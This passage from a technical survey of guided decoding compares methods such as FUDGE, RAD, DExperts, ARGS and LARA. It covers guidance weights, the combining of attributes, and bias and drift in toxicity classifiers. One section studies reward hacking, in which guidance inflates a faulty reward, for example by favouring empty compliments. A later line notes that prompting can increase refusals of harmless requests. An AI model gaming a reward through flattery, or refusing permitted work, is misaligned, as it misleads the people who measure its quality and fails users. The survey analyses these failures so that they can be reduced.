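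Suppose a model is choosing between two next tokens. If it picks the first, every completion has a 50% chance of passing as polite. If it picks the second, half the completions certainly pass and half certainly fail. With w = 2, the shortcut squares the average chance of passing, which gives both tokens a multiplier of 0.25. The correct calculation averages the squared chances, which gives 0.25 for the first token and 0.5 for the second. The two calculations agree for every prefix only when w = 1, so larger weights on a FUDGE-style guide are a heuristic.

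FUDGE's topic experiment used a weight other than 1, and Yang and Klein gave a probabilistic reason for it. Their guide estimated the chance that each of N listed words would appear later in the text. A text can be about space without containing every listed word, so they imagined picking four words at random and requiring only those. Each word then has a 4/N chance of being required, so they multiplied the sum of the log-probabilities by 4/N.

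This is still an approximation, because it averages logarithms instead of probabilities. If one of two listed words has to appear, and their chances are 0.5 and 0.02, picking one at random succeeds 26% of the time. Averaging the logarithms gives 10%. The formula therefore penalises a prefix heavily if it makes any listed word very unlikely.

### How fluency changes with the weight

Deng and Raffel tested RAD on GPT-2 Large at a range of weights, with either 20 or 50 candidate tokens. Toxicity here means average maximum toxicity.

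| Weight | Toxicity, k = 20 | Perplexity, k = 20 | Toxicity, k = 50 | Perplexity, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.265 | 12.5 | 0.267 | 16.9 |
| 50 | 0.183 | 13.1 | 0.183 | 17.6 |
| 100 | 0.148 | 13.7 | 0.146 | 19.0 |
| 200 | 0.114 | 15.9 | 0.112 | 23.6 |
| 300 | 0.099 | 20.0 | 0.099 | 32.8 |

The first reductions in toxicity lowered fluency only slightly. With 20 candidates, raising the weight from 10 to 50 lowered toxicity by 0.082 and increased perplexity by about 0.5. Raising it from 200 to 300 lowered toxicity by only 0.015 and increased perplexity by 4. Per unit of toxicity reduction, perplexity rose more than 40 times as much in the later step as in the earlier one.

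Increasing the weight had the same effect on LLaMA 65B. At a weight of 100, toxicity fell from 0.337 to 0.232 and perplexity rose from 10.4 to 12.3. At 500, toxicity fell to 0.133, but perplexity rose to 28.6 and the share of distinct word pairs dropped from 0.80 to 0.70. Deng and Raffel describe the effect on fluency and diversity as small, but this is true only at the lower weights.

Liu and colleagues found smooth curves for DExperts too. They varied the sentiment weight from −3.4 to 3.4 on 1,000 neutral prompts, and the toxicity weight from 1.0 to 2.2 on 1,000 non-toxic ones. They chose ±3.2 for sentiment because stronger guidance brought smaller gains for the same loss of fluency. They suggest setting the weight to suit the task, since an aggressive marketing pitch needs more positivity than a friendly chatbot.

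Khanov and colleagues found that increasing the guidance weight in ARGS raised the average reward up to a point and then lowered it. They also measured coherence as the similarity between numerical representations of the prompt and the response. Coherence stayed close to that of greedy decoding at weights of 0.5 and 1 but fell at high weights.

The same reward model guided the text and scored the result, so a difference between the reward model and human taste can't explain the fall in reward. Khanov and colleagues suggest that a high weight favours short-term rewards. This fits ARGS, which scores each prefix as if it were a finished response, so the token that scores best now may lead to a worse ending.

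### Text that the guide overrates

A guide can also fail by scoring bad finished texts highly. Guidance then makes those texts more likely, and increasing the guidance weight strengthens this effect. This problem, called reward hacking or over-optimisation, also affects best-of-K when K is large.

Suppose a base model writes a plain answer 60% of the time, a good answer 39% of the time and a string of empty compliments 1% of the time. Their true values are 0, 1 and −1. The guide scores the first two correctly but gives the compliments a 2. Exact guidance towards this faulty reward has the following effect:

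| Weight | Share of compliments | Average guide score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 4% | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 32% | 1.28 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 79% | 1.79 | −0.58 |

Guidance mostly replaces plain answers with good ones at low weights, but at high weights it replaces good answers with compliments. The guide's score keeps rising with the weight, so a developer who looked only at that score would choose the highest weight, which is the worst setting.

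*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that this rise and fall in true reward is inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among finished texts. The class includes best-of-K and a new method called Best-of-Poisson, which comes very close to the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence. Following the target distribution more exactly therefore gives no protection if the reward is wrong. The paper proposes "hedging", which means deliberately optimising less than would maximise the reward model's score. The HedgeTune algorithm searches for the best setting, and in the paper's experiments hedging reduced reward hacking with little computation.

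Diffusion language models have the same problem. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) tested between one and five reward-model adjustments to the logits at each step. More adjustments raised the reward but led to reward hacking after a certain point. This happened with reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, so using a larger one did not solve the problem. The best number of adjustments also differed between datasets, although the main experiments always used three.

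If the reward rises much more than an independent rating, the guide may be exploiting errors in the reward. In the FastGuide experiments, computing a new gradient for every token raised the reward but barely changed a separate judge's quality rating. The two scales differ, so this doesn't prove that the guide was exploiting errors.

Limiting the KL divergence is a simpler precaution. Mudgal and colleagues considered only values below 10 in their controlled decoding experiments, because models beyond that point show clear signs of overfitting to the reward. The limit is only a rule of thumb, since a weight of 5 in the example above does serious damage at a KL divergence of about 3.3.

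### What the candidate set prevents and rules out

Most methods let the guide rescore only tokens that are already likely under the base model. At high weights, this restriction is much of what keeps the text coherent. With RAD's weight of 50, a score advantage of 0.3 multiplies a token's relative probability by about 3 million. If the guide could rescore the whole vocabulary, one token scored too highly could displace an almost certain one.

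*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) compares a model fine-tuned with DPO to the same model before DPO. Among the tokens that are reasonably likely under the fine-tuned model, it picks the one whose probability increased by the largest factor. This uses the DExperts ratio with an unlimited weight. DPO uses fairly small datasets, so the ratio is unreliable for improbable tokens, and maximising it without this restriction typically produced degenerate text.

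A candidate set also limits what guidance can achieve at any weight, and Yang and Klein list this limit as one reason FUDGE can't guarantee the attribute.

How much a larger set helps depends on the attribute. For toxicity, RAD did equally well with 20 and 50 candidates at the same weight, presumably because the 20 likeliest tokens nearly always include a harmless one. Turning a negative prompt positive is harder, since the model has to find words it would seldom choose there. These are Deng and Raffel's results for negative prompts:

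| Candidates | Weight | Positive continuations | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 43.9% | 16.7 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 60 | 53.2% | 25.1 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 30 | 52.3% | 25.0 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 60 | 63.6% | 39.2 | 0.78 |

Doubling the weight with 20 candidates had almost the same effect on sentiment and perplexity as increasing the number of candidates to 50. But the larger set produced more varied text, so a developer who needs more control may do better to add candidates before raising the weight. ARGS gained little from more candidates, with similar results at 10 and 40.

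### Adding attributes together

To ask for two attributes at once, most methods add the signals from two guides. For attributes a and b that a text has or lacks, adding log-probabilities means assuming that

P(a and b | prefix) = P(a | prefix) · P(b | prefix)

This holds if the attributes are independent given the text so far. Yang and Klein assumed this for metre, rhyme and sentence endings in their couplets, which they considered roughly independent. They also assumed it for the words in a topic list, though they admit the assumption may be imperfect there, since a text that contains one word about space is more likely to contain another.

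If two guides measure nearly the same thing, adding them counts the same evidence twice. Suppose a toxicity guide and an insult guide always agree, and both give the scores from the first example. The correct combined probability for "idiot" is still 0.10, but adding the logarithms is equivalent to using 0.01. This has the same effect as giving one guide a weight of 2, and the probability of generating "idiot" falls from 1.1% to 0.1%. Five such guides, each with a weight of 1, would reproduce the table's row for a weight of 5.

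Conflicting attributes cause a different error. Suppose a user wants an answer that is both brief and detailed. After token A, half the completions are only brief and the other half are only detailed. After token B, 40% are both and the rest are neither. Multiplying the separate probabilities gives 0.25 for A and 0.16 for B, so guidance favours A even though only B can produce an answer that is both. A guide trained on the combined label would avoid this mistake, but every new combination would need its own guide.

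Numerical rewards are easier to combine in one respect. Because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, adding two value functions gives exactly the value function for the summed reward, even if the rewards are related. Soft values, however, add up exactly only if the exponentiated rewards are uncorrelated across the possible completions.

When Mudgal and colleagues used controlled decoding to make responses more helpful and harmless, the responses also became longer. To correct this, they added a length penalty as a second reward, using guides trained with the FUDGE rule to choose whole blocks of text. This kept the length close to the base model's, but the responses then won fewer comparisons against the base model. Some of the original gain may have come from length. The penalty also changes which block is chosen, so it would reduce helpfulness somewhat even if the judge ignored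 length. Fine-tuning would have required a new training run for each balance between the two rewards.

When combining attributes, it helps to set the balance between them separately from the overall strength of the guidance. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) does this for models that describe images. One reward discourages mentioning objects that aren't in the image, and the other encourages mentioning all those that are. For each request, the user sets the balance with a number w between 0, where only the reward for completeness counts, and 1, where only the reward for avoiding invented objects does.

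SyRuP also weights its two signals separately. Kim and colleagues argue that the signals are complementary, even though both measure how well a token fits the system prompt. Their results for Qwen2.5-1.5B support this, since using both signals raised the score by more than the sum of their separate gains.

### Setting the balance with a Lagrange multiplier

Developers usually set the balance between helpfulness and safety by hand. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, published in July 2026, presents LARA, a method that calculates this balance from a limit on harm. LARA uses a reward model r for helpfulness and a cost model c for harmfulness. The developer chooses a budget τ, and among distributions whose average cost is at most τ, LARA looks for the one with the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

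The standard way to solve such a problem is to put a price on the cost. LARA replaces the reward with

r(text) − μ · c(text)

where μ is a Lagrange multiplier, the number of points of reward that one point of cost cancels out. (The paper calls it λ.) For any given μ, the best distribution is the familiar target with this net reward in place of r. Raising μ can only lower the average cost or leave it unchanged, so a binary search can find the smallest μ that meets the budget.

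For example, suppose a model is equally likely to write a harmful response with a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, or a safe one with a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. With a guidance weight of 1 and no penalty, the target makes the harmful response 73% likely, and the average cost is 0.46. The average cost falls to −0.5 when the harmful response has a probability of 25%, which requires a penalty weight of μ = 1.05.

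LARA estimates the average cost from samples. The researchers had the base model write 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts. For each value of μ in the search, they reused these responses instead of generating new ones, gave more weight to those with a high net reward, and calculated the weighted average cost.

They tested the calibration on Llama 3.2 3B, using best-of-20 to select the response with the highest net reward. Lower costs mean safer responses.

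| Budget for average cost | μ | Measured average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | no solution | |

The measured cost was just within every achievable budget. The table also shows when a budget is becoming unrealistic. Tightening the budget from −4.25 to −4.50 multiplied μ by ten, and the reward model then hardly influenced the choice.

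A theorem guarantees that LARA's estimate of μ is probably close to the ideal value, given enough prompts and responses. But even if rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, μ lies between 0 and 1 and the guidance weight is 1, the theorem applies only with nearly 10 million responses per prompt. The budget experiment is therefore better evidence that 20 responses are enough. The theorem also covers only the estimate of μ, and the budget limits only the average cost, so a few very harmful responses could still get through.

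The researchers call LARA a heuristic when it is used with methods that adjust individual tokens. The calculation of μ assumes that decoding follows the target distribution over whole texts, but ARGS, PARGS and controlled decoding only approximate that distribution. A developer could check the result by measuring the cost of finished texts at several values of μ, but would have to generate new texts for each value.

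The main comparison used 1,024 prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmfulness. Two specialised models scored the responses. With the calibrated μ of 0.6, best-of-K balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any other decoding method. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, a fine-tuning method, and about as harmless. With no penalty, its responses were very harmful, and with μ = 2 they were less helpful and only slightly safer. Safe RLHF, which fine-tunes the model under the same kind of limit on harmfulness, did best overall.

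Token-by-token guidance did much worse. ARGS, PARGS and CD-Q all made responses more harmless but less helpful than the unguided base model's. CD-Q was the safest of the three, and its harmlessness increased steadily with μ. The researchers attribute its advantage to being trained to predict future reward from a prefix, although they wrote their own version of CD-Q because no public code was available.

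GPT-4o mini also rated the responses, and its scores for best-of-K barely changed between μ = 0, 0.6 and 2. The researchers argue that GPT-4o mini doesn't separate helpfulness from harmlessness well, since its ratings for the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised models. But GPT-4o mini did rate CD-Q's responses as more harmless as μ increased, so it could detect some differences in harmlessness. Another possible explanation is that best-of-K partly exploited errors that the cost model shares with the specialised judges.

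The calibrated μ may also be wrong if users' requests differ from the calibration prompts. As a precaution, the researchers suggest repeating the calculation on many random resamples of the prompts and using one of the higher resulting values of μ. They haven't analysed how well this works, and resampling can't account for kinds of requests that are missing from the calibration prompts.

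## How far the classifiers measure what they are meant to

Most of the toxicity results so far are Perspective API scores. A lower score means less toxic text only if the classifier makes few errors and the guide hasn't learned the same errors.

### Guides and judges with the same errors

Suppose an unguided model writes 1,000 texts. Fifty contain insults, and another 50 are harmless but mention a minority group, so the judge wrongly classifies them as toxic. The judge reports a toxicity rate of 10%. An unbiased guide would remove the 50 insults and lower the reported rate to 5%. A guide with the same bias as the judge would remove all 100 texts and lower it to zero. The biased guide would score better, although it removes no more insults than the unbiased one and also stops the model from writing 50 harmless texts.

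The classifiers that guide generation and those that judge it often come from the same source. Deng and Raffel trained RAD's toxicity guide on comments released by Jigsaw, then used Jigsaw's Perspective as the judge. Ashok and Póczos (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, write that virtually all work on avoiding toxicity uses classifiers trained on this dataset. Hartmann and colleagues argue that such circular evaluation rewards models for inheriting Perspective's biases. They also list DExperts among the methods that took their training labels from Perspective scores, but its toxicity models were trained on human-labelled comments. The circularity is therefore only partial for RAD and DExperts.

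A newer method, TIDE, guides generation with the same classifier that judges its output. In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) make small random changes to the vectors that represent the prompt, have the model complete each version, and score the completions with Perspective. TIDE then moves the vectors in the direction that lowers the score, and stops once the score is below 0.5.

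On GPT-2 Large, TIDE and RAD (with a weight of 75) had the same average toxicity, 0.122, but 0.3% of prompts had at least one completion above 0.5 with TIDE, compared with 6.6% with RAD. TIDE stops at the same 0.5 threshold, which probably explains most of the difference. Saglam and Kalogerias repeated the evaluation with another classifier, Detoxify, and TIDE still did better at similar perplexity. However, Hartmann and colleagues point out that Detoxify was trained on data that Jigsaw released for three public competitions, so it may share some of Perspective's errors.

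### Toxicity scores that changed over time

Perspective's retraining explains why GeDi's average maximum toxicity fell from 0.363 in the 2021 DExperts paper to 0.242 when Deng and Raffel rescored its output in 2023. A new method that scored 0.242 after the retraining would have looked a third less toxic than GeDi's published result without being any better than GeDi.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effects of such changes. The 49% drop in toxic prompts mentioned earlier may be slightly too high, since their counts for RealToxicityPrompts fell from 21,744 before rescoring to 11,676 after, which implies a 46% drop. The number of sentences in the highest quarter of the toxicity range fell from 25,000 to 5,228.

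They also rescored HELM, the 37-model benchmark, which was only about six months old. The scores changed for 13 models, and OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place. The average maximum toxicity of UDDIA, a detoxification method published a few months earlier, fell from 0.332 to 0.236. Scores didn't change by the same proportion for every method, so no single correction factor can convert old scores into new ones.

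Rescoring the continuations alone leaves another inconsistency, because researchers usually report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and many still divide the prompts by their 2020 scores. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts as well, the models looked more toxic, especially on toxic prompts. A likely reason is that the prompts that still counted as toxic were the harsher ones. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend publishing generated texts with the date of scoring, and keeping a control set of texts in each benchmark to detect changes in the classifier.

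Jigsaw stopped handling requests for Perspective access and larger quotas in February 2026, ahead of the shutdown, and it offers no direct help to users who need a replacement. It says there is now less demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The archive is a fixed reference point, but it can't be used to score a new method's output.

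The replacements for Perspective also have problems. OpenAI can change the model behind its free moderation service without renaming the service, which could repeat the problem with Perspective. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two open-weight classifiers, use a definition of harm written in the prompt, so their scores depend on how each researcher words it. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open-weight classifiers reported alongside them.

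### Human ratings after strong detoxification

Even a classifier that never changes could mislead researchers once most of the toxic text is gone. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested this on a 1.4-billion-parameter model in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They filtered toxic documents out of its training data, steered it with PPLM, and had a separate classifier choose among up to four continuations. Together, these methods lowered the toxicity probability from 0.44 to 0.01 on non-toxic prompts and from 0.87 to 0.08 on toxic ones.

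At least three people rated each of 300 continuations per setting. Their average ratings mostly fell along with Perspective's toxicity scores, so the methods did reduce toxicity. But after strong detoxification, the raters judged that most of the texts Perspective scored above 0.75 were harmless. With the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the texts scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

Even if the classifier works as well as before, most of the texts it still flags after detoxification can be harmless. Suppose that 100 texts score above 0.75 for toxicity, and 80 are toxic while 20 are false alarms. If detoxification removes 95% of the toxic texts and none of the false alarms, 24 texts remain, and 20 of them are harmless. Any further improvement in the score would come mainly from suppressing harmless text.

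The same could apply to the lowest scores for guided decoding, such as RAD's at a weight of 300. Human ratings would be needed to show how much of the improvement at high weights was real. Average maximum toxicity is especially sensitive to false alarms because it uses only the highest of 25 scores. The usual 20-token limit can cause more false alarms by cutting a word short and leaving a vulgar fragment. Welbl and colleagues found that Perspective and human raters tended to agree more on longer continuations.

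Human ratings are also an imperfect standard. The raters' agreement, which Welbl and colleagues call fair, was 0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

### African American English and minority groups

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) examines what detoxification does to harmless text by or about minority groups. It tests four methods on GPT-2 Medium: further training on non-toxic comments, PPLM, GeDi, and a filter that keeps the least toxic of ten continuations. All four rely on Jigsaw's labelled comments.

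The first test measured how well the detoxified models predicted non-toxic tweets. Some of the tweets were in African American English (AAE), some were equivalents in White-Aligned English (WAE), and others mentioned minority groups, using words such as "gay" or "Muslim". PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the WAE tweets and by 4.3 on those that mentioned minority groups. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on AAE as on WAE. GeDi, at the strongest setting tested, increased that ratio to almost 400.

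The figure of 400 probably exaggerates the practical effect. A guide that makes a few words in a tweet almost impossible can raise perplexity enormously, even if the model can express the same idea in other words. At GeDi's usual weight of 30, perplexity was nearly infinite, so Xu and colleagues used a weight of 0.3 for their main comparison.

Their second test measured the quality of generated text. The models continued the first halves of 50 AAE and 50 WAE tweets, and three crowdworkers compared each continuation with one from ordinary GPT-2. All four methods made the text less toxic, but quality was consistently worse after AAE prompts. More than 80% of crowdworkers found GeDi's text less relevant to the topic than GPT-2's, and they rated it more relevant half as often after AAE prompts as after WAE prompts.

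Welbl and colleagues found related effects when they filtered training data. Before filtering, their model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but afterwards it did worse on text about women. They also proved that this kind of measurement can miss large effects. If a filter on finished texts accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, the average negative log-probability per token of an n-token text rises by at most −(1/n) · log ε. A filter could therefore make texts about women four times rarer while raising this average by no more than 0.014 for a 100-token text.

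### How labels create the bias

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to two features of the training data. Annotators who don't know AAE often mistake it for toxic language, so some labels are wrong. Minority groups are also often targets of abuse, so words that name them occur in many comments that really are toxic. A classifier can learn to treat the dialect or these words as signs of toxicity. In Jigsaw's early tests, for example, Perspective gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score.

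Even perfect labels would not remove the second problem for a guide that scores prefixes. Suppose that 40% of the training comments that mention gay people are toxic, compared with 10% of other comments. When the model is about to write "gay", the rest of the sentence doesn't exist yet, so the guide may predict a 60% chance of a harmless text, compared with 90% for another word. Guidance with a weight of 1 would then multiply the probability of "gay" relative to the other word by 0.67, and a weight of 5 would multiply it by 0.13.

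Like other guides trained on online comments, this one may also make wrong forecasts for the base model, which might follow "gay" with abuse far less often than the comments do. Training the guide on labelled texts from the base model, as NADO does, would correct this if the labels are right.

### What the proposed remedies have achieved

Better labels are the most direct remedy, but Xu and colleagues only propose them for future work and warn that they could cost more to collect. They also call existing methods for training fair classifiers on biased data far from perfect. Collecting data with fairness in mind may not be enough by itself. The comments in their experiment came from a Jigsaw competition about reducing unintended bias, and the resulting guides were still biased.

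Ashok and Póczos have the base model continue the prompts it will receive in practice, then have a language model label the continuations according to a written description of the attribute. This removes the mismatch between online comments and generated text, but they didn't test whether it leads to fairer treatment of dialects.

Human evaluation has corrected some mistaken conclusions. In tests by Welbl and colleagues, Perspective rated continuations of AAE tweets as more toxic than continuations of WAE tweets, both before and after the training data was filtered. Human raters found little difference, with average toxicity of 0.11 for AAE and 0.10 for WAE before filtering, and 0.02 and 0.04 afterwards. Each figure comes from only 100 texts, and the raters received no instructions about dialect. Human evaluation also exposes raters to abusive text, and it can reveal a guide's bias but not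 remove it.

Guides trained on preferences, such as those in ARGS and GenARM, don't need toxicity labels. A preference can also reflect the whole response, including whether it answers the question. But the people who compare responses may have the same prejudices about dialect as those who label comments. The main ARGS and GenARM experiments don't show that preference training fixes the problem, because they measured reward or overall preference, which could hide worse results for a small group of users.

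### Prompting and guidance on instruction-tuned models

Much of the early work used models that couldn't reliably follow instructions. With a modern chat model, a user can ask for a polite or cheerful answer. According to *From Instruction to Output* (2026), a survey of prompting, this takes fewer resources than fine-tuning and works for more attributes than decoding methods.

Ashok and Póczos compared the approaches on Mistral 7B Instruct. They included NeuroLogic, which continues the text after each candidate token and scores the result, and a reranker that chose among finished texts. Three crowdworkers rated each text from 1 to 10 for how well it met the requirement. The first author wrote the human texts.

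| Method | Non-toxic | Positive | About world news | Exciting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reranking | 6.56 | 7.67 | 7.16 | 6.75 |
| FUDGE | 7.35 | 7.49 | 7.14 | 6.97 |
| NeuroLogic | 7.48 | 7.53 | 7.21 | 7.03 |
| Prompt without examples | 7.86 | 8.11 | 7.89 | 7.53 |
| Prompt with two examples | 7.72 | 7.69 | 7.72 | 7.55 |
| Human writer | 7.92 | 8.04 | 7.84 | 7.44 |

Prompting did best among the automatic methods on all four tasks, although nobody had tuned the prompts. Each method produced at most 50 texts per task, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The comparison also leaves out guidance combined with a prompt, which is how a developer would probably use guidance. DeAL and SyRuP both added guidance to a prompt and did better than the prompt alone.

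Evidence from 2025 and 2026 on style is mixed. In the studies described earlier, FUDGE made a chat model's Japanese easier for learners than a detailed prompt did, and An and colleagues' word table beat a plain instruction on reading level and politeness. Both studies have weaknesses, but they suggest that a guide can still help when an attribute depends heavily on word choice.

In *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection*, Ahmed (2026) guided TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, using a table of how often tokens follow one another in a style corpus. At its best setting, the guide lowered perplexity under a model of *Don Quixote* by 24.7%, while a one-line prompt lowered it by 76.7%. On news headlines, the guide never helped, but fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, lowered perplexity under a model of the headlines by 93.3%.

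The result is better evidence about prompting and fine-tuning than about guides. Ahmed's formula adds the logarithm of a token's probability in the corpus to the token's logit, but only if the table contains that token. These logarithms are negative, so the formula makes the corpus's own words less likely and leaves the logits of all other words unchanged. As the guidance weight increased, the share of token pairs that also occur in *Don Quixote* fell from 47.8% to 14.1%.

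Settings can also undermine a comparison. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (2026) includes DExperts on GPT-2 Large and a prompted Llama 2 chat model about 90 times as large. It lists a guidance weight of 0 for DExperts. If that is correct, the DExperts results are for GPT-2 Large without guidance.

### Length and toxicity on newer models

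The case for guidance is stronger for length, but it depends on how the user states the requirement. In Ashok and Póczos's tests, a prompt produced between one and ten words 78% of the time, compared with 8% for NeuroLogic. NeuroLogic more often produced exactly two sentences (100% against 92%) and exactly three (96% against 88%). Both methods usually missed targets of exactly five or ten words.

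Zhang and colleagues' later length guide scored about twice as high as a prompt that stated the length, but a better prompt might narrow that gap. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) has the model add countdown markers as it writes, and reports far better compliance with the requested length than with an ordinary prompt. The method needs no guide and works with commercial models whose logits are unavailable.

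Recent toxicity tests often use models without safety training. Saglam and Kalogerias compared TIDE with RAD on pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 2 2B because these are more likely to write toxic text. The experiment therefore can't show what a guide would add to a chat model. Ordinary chat training may leave little toxicity to remove, since Meta's Llama 2 chat models produced no toxic responses in the ToxiGen test described earlier. Harmful requests are a harder test. ARGS still reduced unsafe responses to them, though with Llama 3.1 8B it reduced them less than best-of-64 did.

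Rankings of guided methods also depend on the decoding settings. In one test in *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (2024), the paper's method, SASA, lowered the average maximum toxicity of Llama 2 7B from 0.468 to 0.196, while RAD lowered it to 0.342. Saglam and Kalogerias tested GPT-2 Large at a temperature of 0.1, where toxicity was 0.591 without guidance, 0.579 with SASA and 0.134 with RAD. They explain that one token has almost all the probability at low temperatures, so SASA's adjustments rarely change which token is chosen. GeDi also beat DExperts in this test, by 0.297 to 0.527, reversing the 2021 result. Krause and colleagues had chosen GeDi's settings for greedy decoding, which is very similar to sampling at such a low temperature.

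Fine-tuning is still a strong alternative. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) substantially reduced the toxicity of Pythia-2.8B, with little change in fluency, by training it on about 400 million more tokens. This took 0.13% of the computation used to pretrain the model.

Prompting has side effects that toxicity scores don't measure. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight methods on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Changing the prompt tended to reduce unsafe answers, but could also make the models less truthful, more biased and more likely to refuse harmless requests. Adjusting the output improved safety and truthfulness only modestly, but usually did little harm to other abilities. The study excluded guides that need training, so it doesn't show whether FUDGE or RAD would do as little harm.
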